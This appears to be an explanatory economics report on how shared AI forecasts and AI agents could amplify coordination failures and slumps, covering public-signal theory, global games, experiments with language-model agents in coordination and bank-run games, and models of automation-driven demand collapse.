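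Suppose the two signals are equally precise, and an AI model's forecast, which every firm sees, is 6% too low. The firms' private errors cancel out on average, but the forecast's error does not. With r at 0, firms give the forecast half the weight, so their average action is 3% too low. With r at 0.5, the weight rises to two-thirds and the average action is 4% too low. With r at 0.9, the weight is 91% and the average action is 5.5% too low. Angeletos and Pavan (2007), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, studied a broader class of economies and also found that complementarity makes actions more sensitive to public information and the economy more volatile.

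In Morris and Shin's equation, the error in the average action can't exceed the error in the forecast, because the weights on fundamentals and on other firms add up to one. If firms respond fully to fundamentals and also to one another, as in the multiplier equation, the 4% error becomes 8% at r = 0.5. The multiplier enlarges responses to true news as much as it enlarges errors. The change in weights, by contrast, increases the influence of the shared forecast and reduces the influence of what firms know from their own orders and customers.

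When firms' actions are strategic substitutes, firms rely more on their private information to avoid doing what everyone else does. At r = −0.5, the shared forecast would get 40% of the weight, and the average action would be only 2.4% too low.

An AI forecast is a public signal only if firms know that others have received it. A retailer that assumes nobody else consults the model will treat the forecast as private information and has no reason to give it extra weight. The forecast's error may still be correlated with other firms' errors. If the retailer learns that most of its suppliers and customers use the same model, it can also use the forecast to predict their plans.

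Official statistics have caused similar problems. Morris and Shin report that Australia switched from monthly to quarterly trade figures because noise in the monthly figures was making financial markets too volatile. They also mention flawed British earnings data that some blamed for unjustifiably tight credit in 1998. And they quote the economist Paul Krugman, who suggested in 2001 that companies were beginning to invest with the "hair-trigger behavior" of financial investors. In Morris and Shin's model, that would mean a higher r. Agents that revise investment plans whenever new data arrive could have the same effect.

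Morris and Shin's best-known conclusion was that a more precise public signal can make people worse off. Svensson (2006), in a comment also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, showed that this happens in their model only when α/β is less than (2r − 1)(1 − r), which is never more than 1/8. The variance of the public signal's error must then be more than eight times that of a firm's private signal. Svensson considered such a noisy public signal very unlikely from a central bank, which spends far more on economic data than any private firm. If the two signals are equally precise, people are always better off with the public signal than without it.

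Svensson's objection is correct for the measure of welfare that Morris and Shin used, which depends on how far each individual's action is from the fundamentals. But the size of a slump depends on the average action. Suppose a thousand firms have independent private signals with errors of 10%, and then all receive the same forecast, which is as accurate as each private signal. With r at 0.5, each firm's typical error falls from 10% to about 7.5%, but the error of the average action rises from 0.3% to 6.7%. Each firm would have good reason to want the forecast even though it made the economy less stable. The increase would be smaller if the firms' private errors were already correlated, as managers' errors probably are.

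Morris, Shin and Tong, in a reply also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, accepted Svensson's conclusions but noted that they assume independent errors. If a flawed conventional wisdom has already influenced everyone's private signals, a forecast that repeats the flaw can do harm even if it is more precise. In their example, a central bank can use two sources, one of which contains the flaw. Ignoring that source makes the bank's forecast less precise but can reduce people's average squared error from 0.39 to 0.35. The result depends on how strongly the flaw affects the source. If the effect is half as strong as in the example, which Svensson thought more sensible, using both sources is better. The example fits AI models well because they learn from much of the same commentary that managers read.

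In *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information*, James and Lawler (2007) added a central bank that can act on the economy as well as publish information, and found that this considerably strengthened Morris and Shin's original conclusions.

### How small differences between firms can leave one equilibrium

The hiring game has two equilibria partly because both firms know the exact payoffs and each knows that the other knows them. In a *global game*, each firm instead sees a slightly different signal of the fundamentals. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, use an example from Carlsson and van Damme, who first studied such games, to explain how this can leave only one equilibrium.

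Two firms each decide whether to invest. A firm that invests earns θ if the other also invests and θ − 1 if the other doesn't. A firm that stays out earns 0. If both firms know that θ is between 0 and 1, there are two equilibria, one in which both invest and one in which neither does.

Now suppose each firm sees θ with a small private error. A firm whose signal is below 0 will not invest. A firm whose signal is exactly 0 thinks the other is as likely to have a lower signal as a higher one, so it sees at least a 50% chance that the other stays out. Investing would lose it at least 0.5 on average, so it stays out too. A firm with a slightly higher signal can work this out and also stays out, and repeating the argument raises the cutoff below which firms stay out. The same reasoning, starting from firms with signals above 1, lowers the cutoff above which firms invest. Both cutoffs converge to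 1/2, so each firm invests if its signal is above 1/2 and stays out if it is below, however small the errors are.

With many firms, each can find the same answer by assuming that the share of others who will invest is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, which averages 1/2. In the hiring game, a firm that expects half the others to hire earns 6 from hiring and 5.5 from cutting, so it hires. Small private differences would therefore rule out the slump in that example, but not all coordination failures. In the investment game, both firms stay out when θ is between 0 and 1/2, although both would gain by investing together. That slump depends on fundamentals, and a change of mood alone can't cause it.

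A sufficiently precise public signal brings back several equilibria, because firms can again predict one another's choices. Suppose each firm's own signal of θ has an error of 0.1. Under Morris and Shin's condition, a public signal with an error of 0.2 still leaves one equilibrium. A public signal of 1/2 with an error of 0.15 produces several, even though it is less accurate than each firm's own signal. A shared AI forecast could therefore make the economy vulnerable to self-fulfilling pessimism without being especially accurate. In *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, Morris and Shin (2007) acknowledge the criticism that market prices can have the same effect.

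Even if only one equilibrium remains, a gloomy public signal can discourage firms from investing even if they learn almost nothing from it. A firm with good private information may mostly ignore the signal when it estimates θ, but it still expects the other firm to have seen slightly worse private information than its own, and so to be less likely to invest.

Firms can't necessarily solve this by telling one another what they know. In the hiring game, a firm that cuts earns 1 more if the other hires, so each firm wants the other to believe that conditions are good, regardless of its own information. Morris and Shin's survey shows that fully honest communication breaks down in such cases, although firms may still reveal part of what they know. Agents that exchanged forecasts for their firms would face the same problem unless something committed them to honesty.

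### The slow recovery after 2008

Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel apply a global game to the US economy. After the 2007–2009 recession, output began to grow again, but output, consumption and employment settled about 10% below their earlier trends. They argue that the recession moved firms from a state of high production to one of low production, where they stayed after the original cause had gone.

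Firms in the model can pay a fixed cost to use a more productive technology, which is worthwhile only if demand is high. Because each firm sees a slightly different signal of productivity, there is only one equilibrium at any given time, and it depends on how much capital the economy has. When firms produce less, households save less and the capital stock shrinks, which makes the better technology less attractive in the next period. The economy can therefore settle at either a high or a low level of capital.

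The simulated economy returns to normal fairly quickly after a small fall in productivity, but after a fall of three standard deviations in each of three successive quarters, it stays at the low level even when productivity has fully recovered. To test the theory, Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel chose a series of shocks that reproduced measured productivity during the recession and then let the shocks stop. The simulated economy moved to the low level, and output, consumption and employment behaved roughly as they did in reality. Investment fell less than it did in reality, by 32% rather than about 45%, and later settled about 15% below trend rather than 25%.

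The fit is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the model's settings already assume that the economy was in the high state before the recession and the low state afterwards. The balance between reinforcing and offsetting reactions is also close. With the paper's other settings, several equilibria can exist under full information only if firms' average markup over cost is above 50%, and the paper uses an estimate of 52%. A slightly lower markup would weaken the reactions that sustain the two long-run states, but it would not necessarily remove those states, because they also depend on how capital accumulates.

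The model also rules out slumps caused by mood alone, so it doesn't directly show that a wrong forecast could cause one. But in the model, a temporary disturbance can have lasting effects. If mistaken agents led firms to cut investment for long enough, the capital stock would shrink just as it does after a fall in productivity, and correcting the forecasts would not restore it.

Extra government spending usually makes matters worse in this model, because it displaces the private investment that a recovery needs. But when the economy is about to fall into the low state, extra spending can help, and may raise output by as much as three times the amount spent. So whether anything offsets the error in time may depend on policymakers recognizing that moment.

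### Why shared errors can raise average earnings

In the original two-firm game, suppose both firms should hire, but each firm's agent wrongly recommends cutting 10% of the time, and the firms follow the advice. Both firms cut 1% of the time if the errors are independent, and 10% of the time if the agents always make the same error.

| Outcome | Total earnings | Probability, independent errors | Probability, shared errors |
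|---|---|---|---|
| Both hire | 20 | 81% | 90% |
| One hires, one cuts | 8 | 18% | 0% |
| Both cut | 10 | 1% | 10% |
| Average total earnings | | 17.74 | 19 |

Each firm cuts equally often in both cases, so the difference comes only from timing. Total earnings fall by 12 when one firm cuts alone. Two separate mistakes therefore cost 24, compared with 10 when both firms cut at once. Partial correlation has a smaller effect in the same direction. At a correlation of 0.3, which is within the range found in tests of language models, both firms cut 3.7% of the time and average total earnings are about 18.1.

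The result would reverse if a cut by only one firm did little damage, as might happen with two carmakers when one can supply the other's customers. If a cut by one firm reduced total earnings by less than 5, two mistakes made at separate times would cost less than two made at once, so shared errors would lower average total earnings.

Average earnings also leave out much of what makes a slump harmful. The table omits the wages that workers lose, and twice as many workers lose their jobs when both firms cut as when only one does. With a thousand firms, an average of 900 hire in any period whether the errors are independent or shared, but the standard deviation is about 9.5 firms with independent errors and 300 with shared ones.

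Joint cuts may also last longer, because neither firm gains by being the first to hire again. As in the earlier example with a thousand firms, slumps lasting three periods instead of one would eliminate the advantage of shared errors.

Two firms might still prefer to use the same agent. As long as slumps are short, each earns more when both use the same one, so neither has a financial reason to choose a different one. But if one firm did, their workers would be much less likely to all lose their jobs at once.

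## How AI agents choose when the payoff depends on others' choices

The equilibrium that firms reach in the hiring game depends on what each expects the other to do. If AI agents make the decision, it depends on what the agents expect of one another, or simply on how alike they are. Researchers have started to test this by having AI agents play the kinds of games that economists have long used to study people.

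### Naming the same city

In the simplest of these games, two players each name a city and earn a reward only if they name the same one. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, by Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, tested 301 people and 16 language models on 12 open questions of this kind (a city, a colour, a flower, a positive number). One group of people only had to give a valid answer, a second could earn a bonus by matching another person's answer, and a third could earn one by giving a different answer. The models received similar instructions for each of the three conditions, but no money, and answered each question 50 times per condition. The table shows how often two independent answers agreed.

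| Agreement between | No reward for matching or differing | Matching pays | Differing pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

*Algorithmic monoculture* means that many decision-makers use the same or very similar algorithms. Ballestero and colleagues distinguish primary monoculture, the similarity that exists when nobody gains by matching, from strategic monoculture, the change in similarity that incentives produce. A reward for matching raised agreement by 14 percentage points among copies of a model and by 17 points among people. The models matched more often than people mainly because they were so similar even without the reward.

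The models still responded to the incentive. When asked for any positive number, they chose 1 about 6% of the time, but when rewarded for matching the other player's number, they chose it 79% of the time. The number 1 is a *focal point*, an answer that stands out enough for each player to expect the other to choose it.

Models varied widely around these averages. Copies of Google's Gemma 3 gave the same answer more than 90% of the time under all three sets of instructions, even when they were rewarded for giving different answers. Copies of DeepSeek's R1 gave the same answer 65% of the time when there was no reward and 11% of the time when they were rewarded for differing.

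Copies of a model struggle to choose differently from each other because good reasoning doesn't help them do it. When the models were rewarded for choosing differently, they usually discussed picking something obscure in their written reasoning. This is sensible, but two copies that both look for an obscure city can settle on the same one. To differ reliably, they need either a difference between them or a source of randomness.

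Ballestero and colleagues tried several ways of supplying these. Pairing different models helped most, as the table shows. Raising the *temperature*, a setting that makes a model's output more random, reduced agreement whether or not matching was rewarded, so it improved results when the models had to differ and worsened them when they had to match. Giving the models personas, based on the age, occupation and other traits of the human subjects, made copies behave a little more like people. But across pairs of all the models, personas made matching harder without making it easier to differ.

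The models were already capable of giving different answers more often. When Ballestero and colleagues told them to list up to 100 valid answers and pick one at random, copies of the same model agreed only 12% of the time, less than half as often as when they were simply rewarded for differing.

### Staying in a fund or leaving it

Naming cities doesn't show whether agents would reach the better of two equilibria, because every match pays the same. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Ex Machina*, used a game in which one equilibrium is better than the other. Fifty investors each hold one share in a fund. Thirty of them can either redeem their share now for 1 or stay, and the other 20 always stay. The fund has to sell assets worth 1.25 for every 1 it pays out, so each redemption hurts those who remain. If W investors redeem, each one who stays earns

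2θ × (50 − 1.25W)/(50 − W),

where θ measures how good the fund's investments are, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Suppose θ is 0.6. Staying earns 1.2 if nobody redeems, 1 if 20 investors do, and about 0.79 if all 29 of the other active investors do. An investor should stay if fewer than 20 others redeem, and redeem if more than 20 do. As in the hiring game, there are two equilibria, and everyone prefers the one in which all stay. Both equilibria exist whenever θ is between 0.5 and just over 0.76. Whatever the others do, an investor should redeem if θ is below that range and stay if it is above.

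Anand and colleagues gave the 30 decisions to two kinds of AI agent. The first used *Q-learning*, a trial-and-error method already common in automated trading. A Q-learning agent isn't given the rules of the game. It keeps an estimate of what each action earns at each level of θ. After every round, it updates the estimate for the action it chose, moving it a tenth of the way towards what the action earned in that round. It usually chooses the action with the higher estimate but sometimes picks one at random, doing so less often as the 500,000 rounds progress.

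These agents coordinated almost perfectly. All 30 redeemed when θ was below about 0.56, and all 30 stayed when it was above. An investor that expected each of the others to decide by tossing a coin would switch at the same point. Economists call the equilibrium this rule selects *risk-dominant*. The agents therefore reached the better equilibrium over almost four-fifths of the range of θ that has two equilibria. In the hiring game, the equilibrium in which both firms hire is also risk-dominant.

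The results were much worse when the fund could default. In this version, the fund's investments double in value with probability θ and otherwise become worthless, so the average return is the same as before. The Q-learning agents redeemed when θ was below about 0.85, which is well into the range where staying is better whatever the others do.

For example, suppose θ is 0.8 and everybody stays, so staying earns 2 in four rounds out of five, or 1.6 on average. If an agent's estimate is 1.6, five defaults in a row reduce it to 0.94, which is less than the certain 1 from redeeming. Such a run is rare, but the agents play for a very long time. After an agent switches to redeeming, it learns about staying only from occasional experiments. These become rarer as training goes on, so it may never correct the mistake. Psychologists call this the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's remark that a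 cat burned by a hot stove lid will not sit on a cold one either. Slower learning delayed the problem but did not remove it.

The second kind of agent was a language model, DeepSeek's R1, which received the rules and decided once, without training rounds. Each of the 30 investors was a separate run of the model with identical instructions and the temperature set to zero. When θ was very high or very low, they all made the right choice. At values in between, some stayed and some redeemed.

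The runs differed because the model made different assumptions about the other investors, though it correctly calculated in its written reasoning how many redemptions would make staying a mistake. With θ at 0.55, it stayed when it expected everyone to aim for the best joint outcome, and redeemed when it expected caution from the others, gave even odds, or guarded against the worst case. Default risk had almost no effect on its choices because it compared average returns and had no string of losses to learn from.

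Anand and colleagues then hid θ and gave each investor a private estimate of it, with an error of up to 0.05. As the theory of global games predicts, this made the investors' expectations agree. At a θ of 0.55, the investor in every run now assumed that the others would redeem if their estimates fell below some cutoff. The investor redeemed in 16 runs and stayed in 14, but only because its estimate differed between runs.

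Shared expectations didn't guarantee a good outcome, however. The theoretical cutoff, which the investors followed closely, is about 0.57, so when θ is between 0.5 and 0.57, many of them leave a fund that would have paid them more if all had stayed. Disagreement can also be useful, because when θ is 0.6, those who stay still earn 1.07 if 15 investors redeem, while the 20 who cannot leave get only 0.75 if all 30 others redeem.

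These results come from one language model and three repetitions of each experiment, so other models might divide differently or not at all.

### Why copies match words but split over a fund

Language models were much better than people at choosing matching words, but copies of one model could not agree on whether to leave a fund. A difference in the models used can't explain this contrast, because a version of DeepSeek's R1 took part in both experiments. Its copies gave the same word 75% of the time when they were rewarded for matching.

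The main difference is that copies can match words without predicting each other's answers. They will often agree if each gives the first answer its training suggests. In the fund game, the model has to make an assumption about how other investors will behave, and there are good arguments for several. Anand and colleagues think tiny numerical differences between runs were enough to lead the model to one argument or another. Copies whose training leads them to name the same city won't necessarily make the same assumption about other investors.

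The two results are also closer than they look. Agreement of 72% is remarkable when players can name any city in the world, but two people choosing between two options by coin toss would agree half the time. Even if the 30 investors split, with 25 staying and five redeeming, about 71% of pairs would agree.

In the fund game, as in the hiring game, one option is safer than the other. Redeeming pays 1 for certain, while the return from staying depends on what the others do. Cutting jobs earns at least 5, while hiring can earn as little as 2. The fund game is therefore a better guide than the word game to how agents might choose between hiring and cutting.

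### Copying what others have done

Investors in the fund game could not see one another's decisions, but firms often can. They may then *herd*, setting aside their own information to follow others. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), a Federal Reserve working paper, tests whether language models herd less than people. Cipriani and Guarino ran the original experiment with 32 finance professionals in London, and the paper repeats it with four language models.

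In the experiment, traders deal in an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each trader sees the price, the earlier trades and a private signal that is right 70% of the time, and then buys, sells or does nothing. In one version, the price fully reflects what earlier trades revealed, so traders should always follow their own signals. The AI models did so in 61% of decisions and the professionals in 46%. In another version, the price responds too slowly to trades, so copying a run of buyers is sometimes profitable. The models followed their own signals in 97% of decisions, compared with 51% for the professionals.

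But some of that independence was a mistake. In an updated presentation, Hansen and Lee (2026) describe a case in which earlier traders had bought four times and sold once, and the price was 62. Given a bad signal, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet valued the asset at 30 and chose to sell. Given the earlier trades, the asset was worth 83 on average even with the bad signal, so the model should have bought. The models never copied earlier traders, although copying was the most profitable choice in about 37% of their decisions.

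When Hansen and Lee told the models when copying would be profitable, the models herded in 47% of decisions, and their average expected profit rose from 3.8 to about 15. Trading firms would have good reason to give their agents similar guidance, though newer models may not need it. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini and colleagues (2026) found that advanced large models often respond rationally in tasks that involve forming beliefs. A model that drew the right conclusions from earlier trades would herd more in this market than the older models Hansen and Lee tested.

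Models may also copy others more when they have no other information. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* describes an experiment in which each agent held one of two meaningless opinions, saw a list of everyone's current opinions and then chose again. Groups of agents running on GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus reached complete agreement without being told to conform. An agent with detailed data on its own firm's orders is more like Hansen and Lee's traders, while one planning a move into an unfamiliar market may be more like the agents in this experiment.

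Agents can also make the same mistake without herding if they all read the same faulty forecast or misread a correct one. For example, when Hansen and Lee used red for good news and green for bad, the models bought on bad news and sold on good news in a quarter of their decisions. The models made no such errors when green meant good. However, the experiment gave each trader its own signal, and Hansen and Lee set aside the risk from many firms using the same model. *Machine Spirits* (2026), a study of simulated markets, concludes that it is hard to know whether a bubble will form when language models trade with one another.

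### When agents need to spread out

Sometimes a firm gains by doing what others don't, as when a market has room for only a few new suppliers. In these cases, firms' reactions can partly offset a shared mistake, but only if the firms act differently from one another. Copies of a model had difficulty doing this even when naming cities.

In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) tested this with current models. Sixteen agents each had one computing job to finish and could send it to either of two simulated servers. In one setup, server A could handle six jobs per round and server B two. When agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna could see how many requests each server had received, all 16 chose A. The ten whose jobs A rejected all switched to B, and the eight still waiting then all went back to A. All 12 groups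 did this. When the researchers hid the request counts, rejected agents mostly tried A again, and the jobs finished sooner.

In the main experiment, server A had recovered from a failure, but the status report still listed it as down. In one test, nine jobs remained with one round left, and the two servers could have completed eight of them. Ezaki and colleagues showed the agents a record of a job that had just succeeded on A. When the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and also had a note that A could recover, all nine chose A in each of 24 trials, so six jobs were completed and B stood idle. If any one agent had chosen B while the others still chose A, its job would have been certain to succeed, compared with a two-in-three chance on A.

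The shared record was accurate, and missed deadlines fell from about 30% without it to 19% with it. But all five models in the study left some capacity unused after seeing such a record.

Ezaki and colleagues gave each agent a number without saying what it was for. When the numbers within a group were different, agents using two of the models, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, spread their requests more evenly and completed more jobs than when the numbers were identical. Firms' own data might have a similar effect if it differs enough between firms to change their agents' choices.

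Mori and Johnson (2026) report worse results in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*. They tested four agents with room for two. Agents running on larger models exceeded capacity in 72.5% of rounds and those on smaller models in 53.8%, compared with about 31% if each agent had tossed a coin. They caution that other settings varied along with model size, so the comparison doesn't prove that larger models are worse.

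Their explanation is that similar reasoning makes agents' requests move together, but some of their results suggest a simpler cause. In 89% of rounds, three agents instructed to be optimistic exceeded a capacity of one, even though the ups and downs in their requests were almost uncorrelated. All three agents asked too often, a shared bias that averaging cannot remove.

Mixing different models might not solve the problem. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, found that when capacity was scarce, a mixture of small models that learned from experience overloaded it more often than the simplest group did. But Johnson calculated the simplest group's results by assuming that each agent tossed its own coin. Real copies of one model may not behave so independently, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether firms would be better off sharing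 a model.

In an industry, a correction could overshoot. If a carmaker closes a factory and every rival's agent plans to win all of its customers, the rivals will together build too much capacity. The overshoot would probably be milder than in the server experiments, because firms can expand gradually while watching their orders.

### Could agents choose the better equilibrium?

These experiments also bear on the possibility that AI agents might escape slumps in which human managers, unsure of one another, would stay stuck. If two firms' agents always make the same choice, the hiring game can only end with both firms earning 10 or both earning 5, so an agent that recognized this would hire. Copies of the same model have particular reason to think this way, since each can infer that the other will probably reach the same conclusion.

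There is some support for this. Without default risk, the Q-learning agents settled on the better equilibrium over most of the range where two existed. In the language-model version, the agents expected the best joint outcome in more runs as θ rose. Fewer investors redeemed when Anand and colleagues described the same game without mentioning a fund or money. They suspect that financial language triggers a caution that models learn when developers train them on human ratings.

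There is weaker evidence that copies take their similarity into account when choosing. When Ballestero and colleagues told models that the other player was an identical copy, agreement changed by only about two percentage points in the helpful direction.

However, agents wouldn't need to coordinate perfectly, because once more than 3/7 of firms hire, the remaining firms gain by hiring too. The outcome depends on whether most agents lean toward hiring or against it, and their ability to match each other's choices doesn't determine that.

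Several things could make AI agents lean towards cutting. Cutting is the safer choice, and the R1 runs that guarded against the worst case redeemed. An agent that learns from results might hire too early in a recovery, lose money and then avoid hiring for too long, as the Q-learning investors avoided staying invested. A gloomy forecast that every agent reads would also make cutting the obvious choice for agents trying to match each other. Agents may act on such a forecast more readily than people would, since *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found that AI traders' stated expectations translated more directly into trades than people's do.

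Firms that instructed their agents to assume other firms will hire would face the same coordination problem when writing those instructions, because each firm writes its own. A company that supplies models to thousands of firms could solve the problem by building the assumption into its models. But the firms that followed the models' advice would then all make the same mistake of hiring even when customers' underlying demand had fallen.

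## Hiring, layoffs and collapses in demand

Layoffs are the most direct way for one firm's decision to reduce other firms' sales. Two economic models from 2026 describe what happens when many firms replace workers with AI. In both, firms can damage their own market, but the models differ on whether firms could recover simply by acting together. Both models assume that well-informed firms, rather than AI agents, decide how many employees to keep, so they are only indirectly relevant to the danger of shared mistakes.

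### When every firm automates too much

In March 2026, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas set out their layoff model, in which N identical firms each have the same number of tasks. A worker does a task for a wage w and AI does it for a lower cost c, so automating a task saves s = w − c. Each firm chooses α, the share of its tasks to automate, and starts with the easiest. Fitting AI to the rest gets steadily harder, which adds a cost of kα²/2 per task.

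Workers spend a share λ of their income on the firms' products. Those who lose their jobs replace a share η of their lost wages through new jobs or benefits, so each automated task removes ℓ = λ(1 − η)w of spending. The firms divide total spending equally. If ᾱ is the average share of tasks automated across all firms, automation changes a firm's profit per task by

sα − kα²/2 − ℓᾱ.

A firm's own choice makes up only 1/N of the average, so automating slightly more earns it s − ℓ/N − kα. It stops when this reaches zero, at

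α = (s − ℓ/N)/k.

If the firms chose a single rate together, ᾱ would equal α and they would count the whole loss of spending. The rate that earns them the most is then

α = (s − ℓ)/k.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas illustrate the gap with a wage of 1, an AI cost of 0.3, and workers who spend half their income in the sector and replace 30% of the income they lose. These values give s = 0.7 and ℓ = 0.35. With k = 1 and many firms, each firm automates 70% of its tasks, although 35% would be best for them jointly. Two competing firms would each automate 52.5%, and a monopolist would automate 35% because it would bear the whole loss in demand.

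At an automation rate of 70%, lost sales and the cost of integrating the AI cancel out the entire saving, so firms earn exactly what they would have if none had automated. If all firms automated at 35%, each would earn about 0.06 more per task. Workers' total income falls by 49% at the higher rate and by 24.5% at the lower one. But a firm that automated at 35% while the others stayed at 70% would earn 0.06 less per task than they do.

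In this model, a firm's best choice doesn't depend on what other firms do. Other firms' layoffs reduce its sales, but by the same amount no matter how many of its own tasks it automates. The complementarity strength r is therefore zero, and there is only one equilibrium.

More productive AI widens the gap between the two rates. Each firm hopes to win customers from its rivals by producing more, and these gains cancel out when all firms do it. But prices would also fall, so people could buy more with each dollar. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas don't claim that better AI would leave people worse off overall.

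### When a team pays only if other firms keep theirs

Banerjee and Wang (2026), in *The Reverse Big Push*, reach a different result by changing how firms pay for labour and AI. They model one region's service firms, such as law offices, accountants and design studios, all of which already use AI. A firm can keep a full team of specialists to work with the AI, or it can let the AI take over part of the team's work. The full team improves the service, so the firm can charge more and pays a smaller share of its sales to the AI supplier. But the team's salaries are fixed, whereas AI fees rise and fall with the amount of work. A firm therefore does better with a full team when it is busy and by automating when it has little work.

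The firms' workload depends partly on their own payrolls, because specialists spend some of their wages locally. When a firm automates, part of that money leaves the region. The higher usage fees go to an AI supplier elsewhere, and the savings on salaries also leave if the firm's owners live elsewhere.

For example, suppose a full team costs 200 in wages and automating cuts that to 100. Usage fees take 10% of sales at a firm with a full team and 35% at an automated firm. If M is a firm's sales, a full team saves 0.25M in fees but costs an extra 100 in wages, so keeping it is more profitable only if sales are above 400. Clients outside the region spend 340 at each firm, and workers spend 40% of their wages at local firms. Sales per firm are then 420 if all firms keep their teams and 380 if all automate. If the owners live elsewhere, one firm's profit is as follows.

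| One firm's profit | All others keep teams | All others automate |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps its team | 178 | 142 |
| It automates | 173 | 147 |

These payoffs have the same structure as the hiring game. Both outcomes are equilibria, and every firm earns more when all keep their teams. No firm in the automated region rebuilds its team alone, because it would pay another 100 in salaries and save only 95 in fees, and almost all of its new employees' local spending would go to other firms. Unlike the layoff model, this is a coordination failure, because each firm would want its team back if the others rebuilt theirs.

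Banerjee and Wang call this a big push in reverse, because in the original version firms create customers for one another by paying higher wages.

In practice firms can't reorganize at any moment, so Banerjee and Wang let each firm reorganize only at random dates. If firms look only at current sales, the outcome depends on how many have teams at the start. In the example, sales are above 400 when more than half of the firms have teams, so the others rebuild theirs at their next chance to reorganize. When fewer than half have teams, the remaining teams gradually disappear.

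Firms that look ahead also consider their sales up to their next chance to reorganize, so expectations matter much more. Suppose a firm gets such a chance every two years on average, discounts future profits at 5% a year and pays nothing to switch. Banerjee and Wang's formulas then imply that the region could move to either equilibrium from any starting point where between about 5% and 95% of firms have teams. Within that range, whichever choice a firm expects the others to make, rebuilding or automating, is the more profitable one for it too. The costs of recruiting and training a new team would narrow the range.

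Expectations matter less if random shocks keep changing how profitable automation is. When firms can also reorganize very often, Banerjee and Wang find that the economy moves to the risk-dominant equilibrium, much as in the global games discussed earlier. A small improvement in AI can then cause a large change. If better AI reduced an automated firm's fees from 35% of sales to 34%, keeping a full team would be worthwhile only if about 92% of firms did so, up from 50%. Automation would become risk-dominant, although firms would still earn more if they all kept their teams.

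### A lasting tax or a temporary transfer

In the layoff model, an agreement among firms to stop automating at 35% would not hold, because each firm could earn about 0.06 more per task by breaking it. A universal basic income would support spending, but neither it nor a tax on profits would change what a firm gains by automating one more task.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas therefore propose a tax of ℓ(1 − 1/N) on each automated task, which charges a firm for the sales its rivals lose as a result. With many firms and the numbers above, the tax is 0.35, or about a third of a worker's wage, and it lowers the share of tasks that firms automate to 35%. If the government repealed the tax, firms would return to 70%. The tax could shrink over time if the government used the revenue to retrain displaced workers and they found better jobs. To collect the tax, the government would have to observe how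 much each firm automates, and if only one country imposed it, firms could move the automated work abroad.

As a remedy, Banerjee and Wang propose that automated firms pay firms with full teams. Let x be the share of firms with teams and t the advantage the scheme gives a firm with a team over an automated one. Each automated firm pays xt and each firm with a team receives (1 − x)t, so the payments balance and the scheme needs no public money.

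In the example, a firm that rebuilds its team alone loses 5. Ignoring recruiting and training costs, any payment t above 5 would be enough to start a recovery, and the payments could stop once more than half of the firms had teams. Banerjee and Wang prefer a larger t, between 26 and 36 in the example, to reflect the wages and profits that each team creates at other firms. Even at that size, nobody pays anything once every firm has a team.

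Governments already run schemes of this kind for electric cars. California and China require carmakers to earn credits by selling electric cars, and those that sell too few buy credits from those that sell more. According to Banerjee and Wang, Tesla sold $6.5 billion of credits to other carmakers under these and similar schemes between 2023 and 2025.

Even with the transfer, more than one path may remain possible, in which case someone also has to persuade firms that the others will rebuild. Banerjee and Wang find that letting automation continue can be better than paying for a recovery if few teams are left and new ones are expensive to recruit and train.

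A government would need to know which of the two problems it faced. Where automating is always in each firm's interest, firms would automate again as soon as a temporary transfer ended. A permanent tax would be unnecessary in a region that could sustain its teams once they recovered. One practical way to tell would be to check whether automated firms start hiring again when their sales rise.

### How much depends on the assumptions

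The results of both models depend on displaced workers losing income for some time. If workers in the layoff model replaced 80% of their lost wages instead of 30%, ℓ would fall to 0.1 and the best joint rate would rise to 60%, much closer to the 70% that firms choose. With full replacement, the gap would disappear. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider full replacement unlikely because workers displaced in the past have suffered large, lasting earnings losses.

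In the regional example, if displaced workers quickly replaced half of their lost earnings and spent the new income locally, sales in the automated region would be 400 instead of 380, and a firm could rebuild its team without losing money. If they replaced more than half, automation would no longer be an equilibrium.

How fast workers find new jobs depends on how fast firms adopt AI. Axios' *Fed governor Barr* (2026) describes two scenarios that Federal Reserve governor Barr set out in February. In one, unemployment rises somewhat for a while, but many workers retrain and keep their jobs or find new ones. In the other, AI spreads so quickly that layoffs soar and a large share of people become almost unemployable. Barr thought existing research best fitted the gradual scenario, but he did not rule out the other.

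Falling wages would also weaken both results, because they make it cheaper to keep workers. If the wage in the layoff model fell from 1 to 0.8, firms would automate 50% of tasks, although 22% would be best for them jointly. The gap would be 28 percentage points instead of 35. In the regional example, a drop of about 6% in specialists' wages would make it profitable to rebuild a single team, even after allowing for the spending lost through lower pay. The slump therefore lasts only if wages hardly fall when firms cut half of the specialists' jobs.

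The two models give different results when owners spend their profits. In the layoff model, owners initially spend nothing in the sector. If they spent some of their savings from automation there, that would replace part of the lost demand. With the numbers above and no cost of integrating AI, total spending would stop falling once owners spent half of what they saved. Banerjee and Wang find that local ownership doesn't remove their trap, and under some conditions widens the range in which it can occur, because usage fees leave the region regardless of who owns the firms.

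That assumption suits a city better than a country with large AI companies of its own. When a law firm in Ohio pays an AI supplier in California, the money leaves Ohio but can still pay for wages and data centres elsewhere in the United States. A country that imports its AI is more like Banerjee and Wang's region.

Neither model includes a central bank that responds to the slump. The regional model assumes that the city shares an interest rate with the rest of the country. This is reasonable for one city, since a central bank won't cut rates because of a slump among one city's law firms. If the same slump hit every city, the central bank could cut rates to support spending while firms rebuilt their teams.

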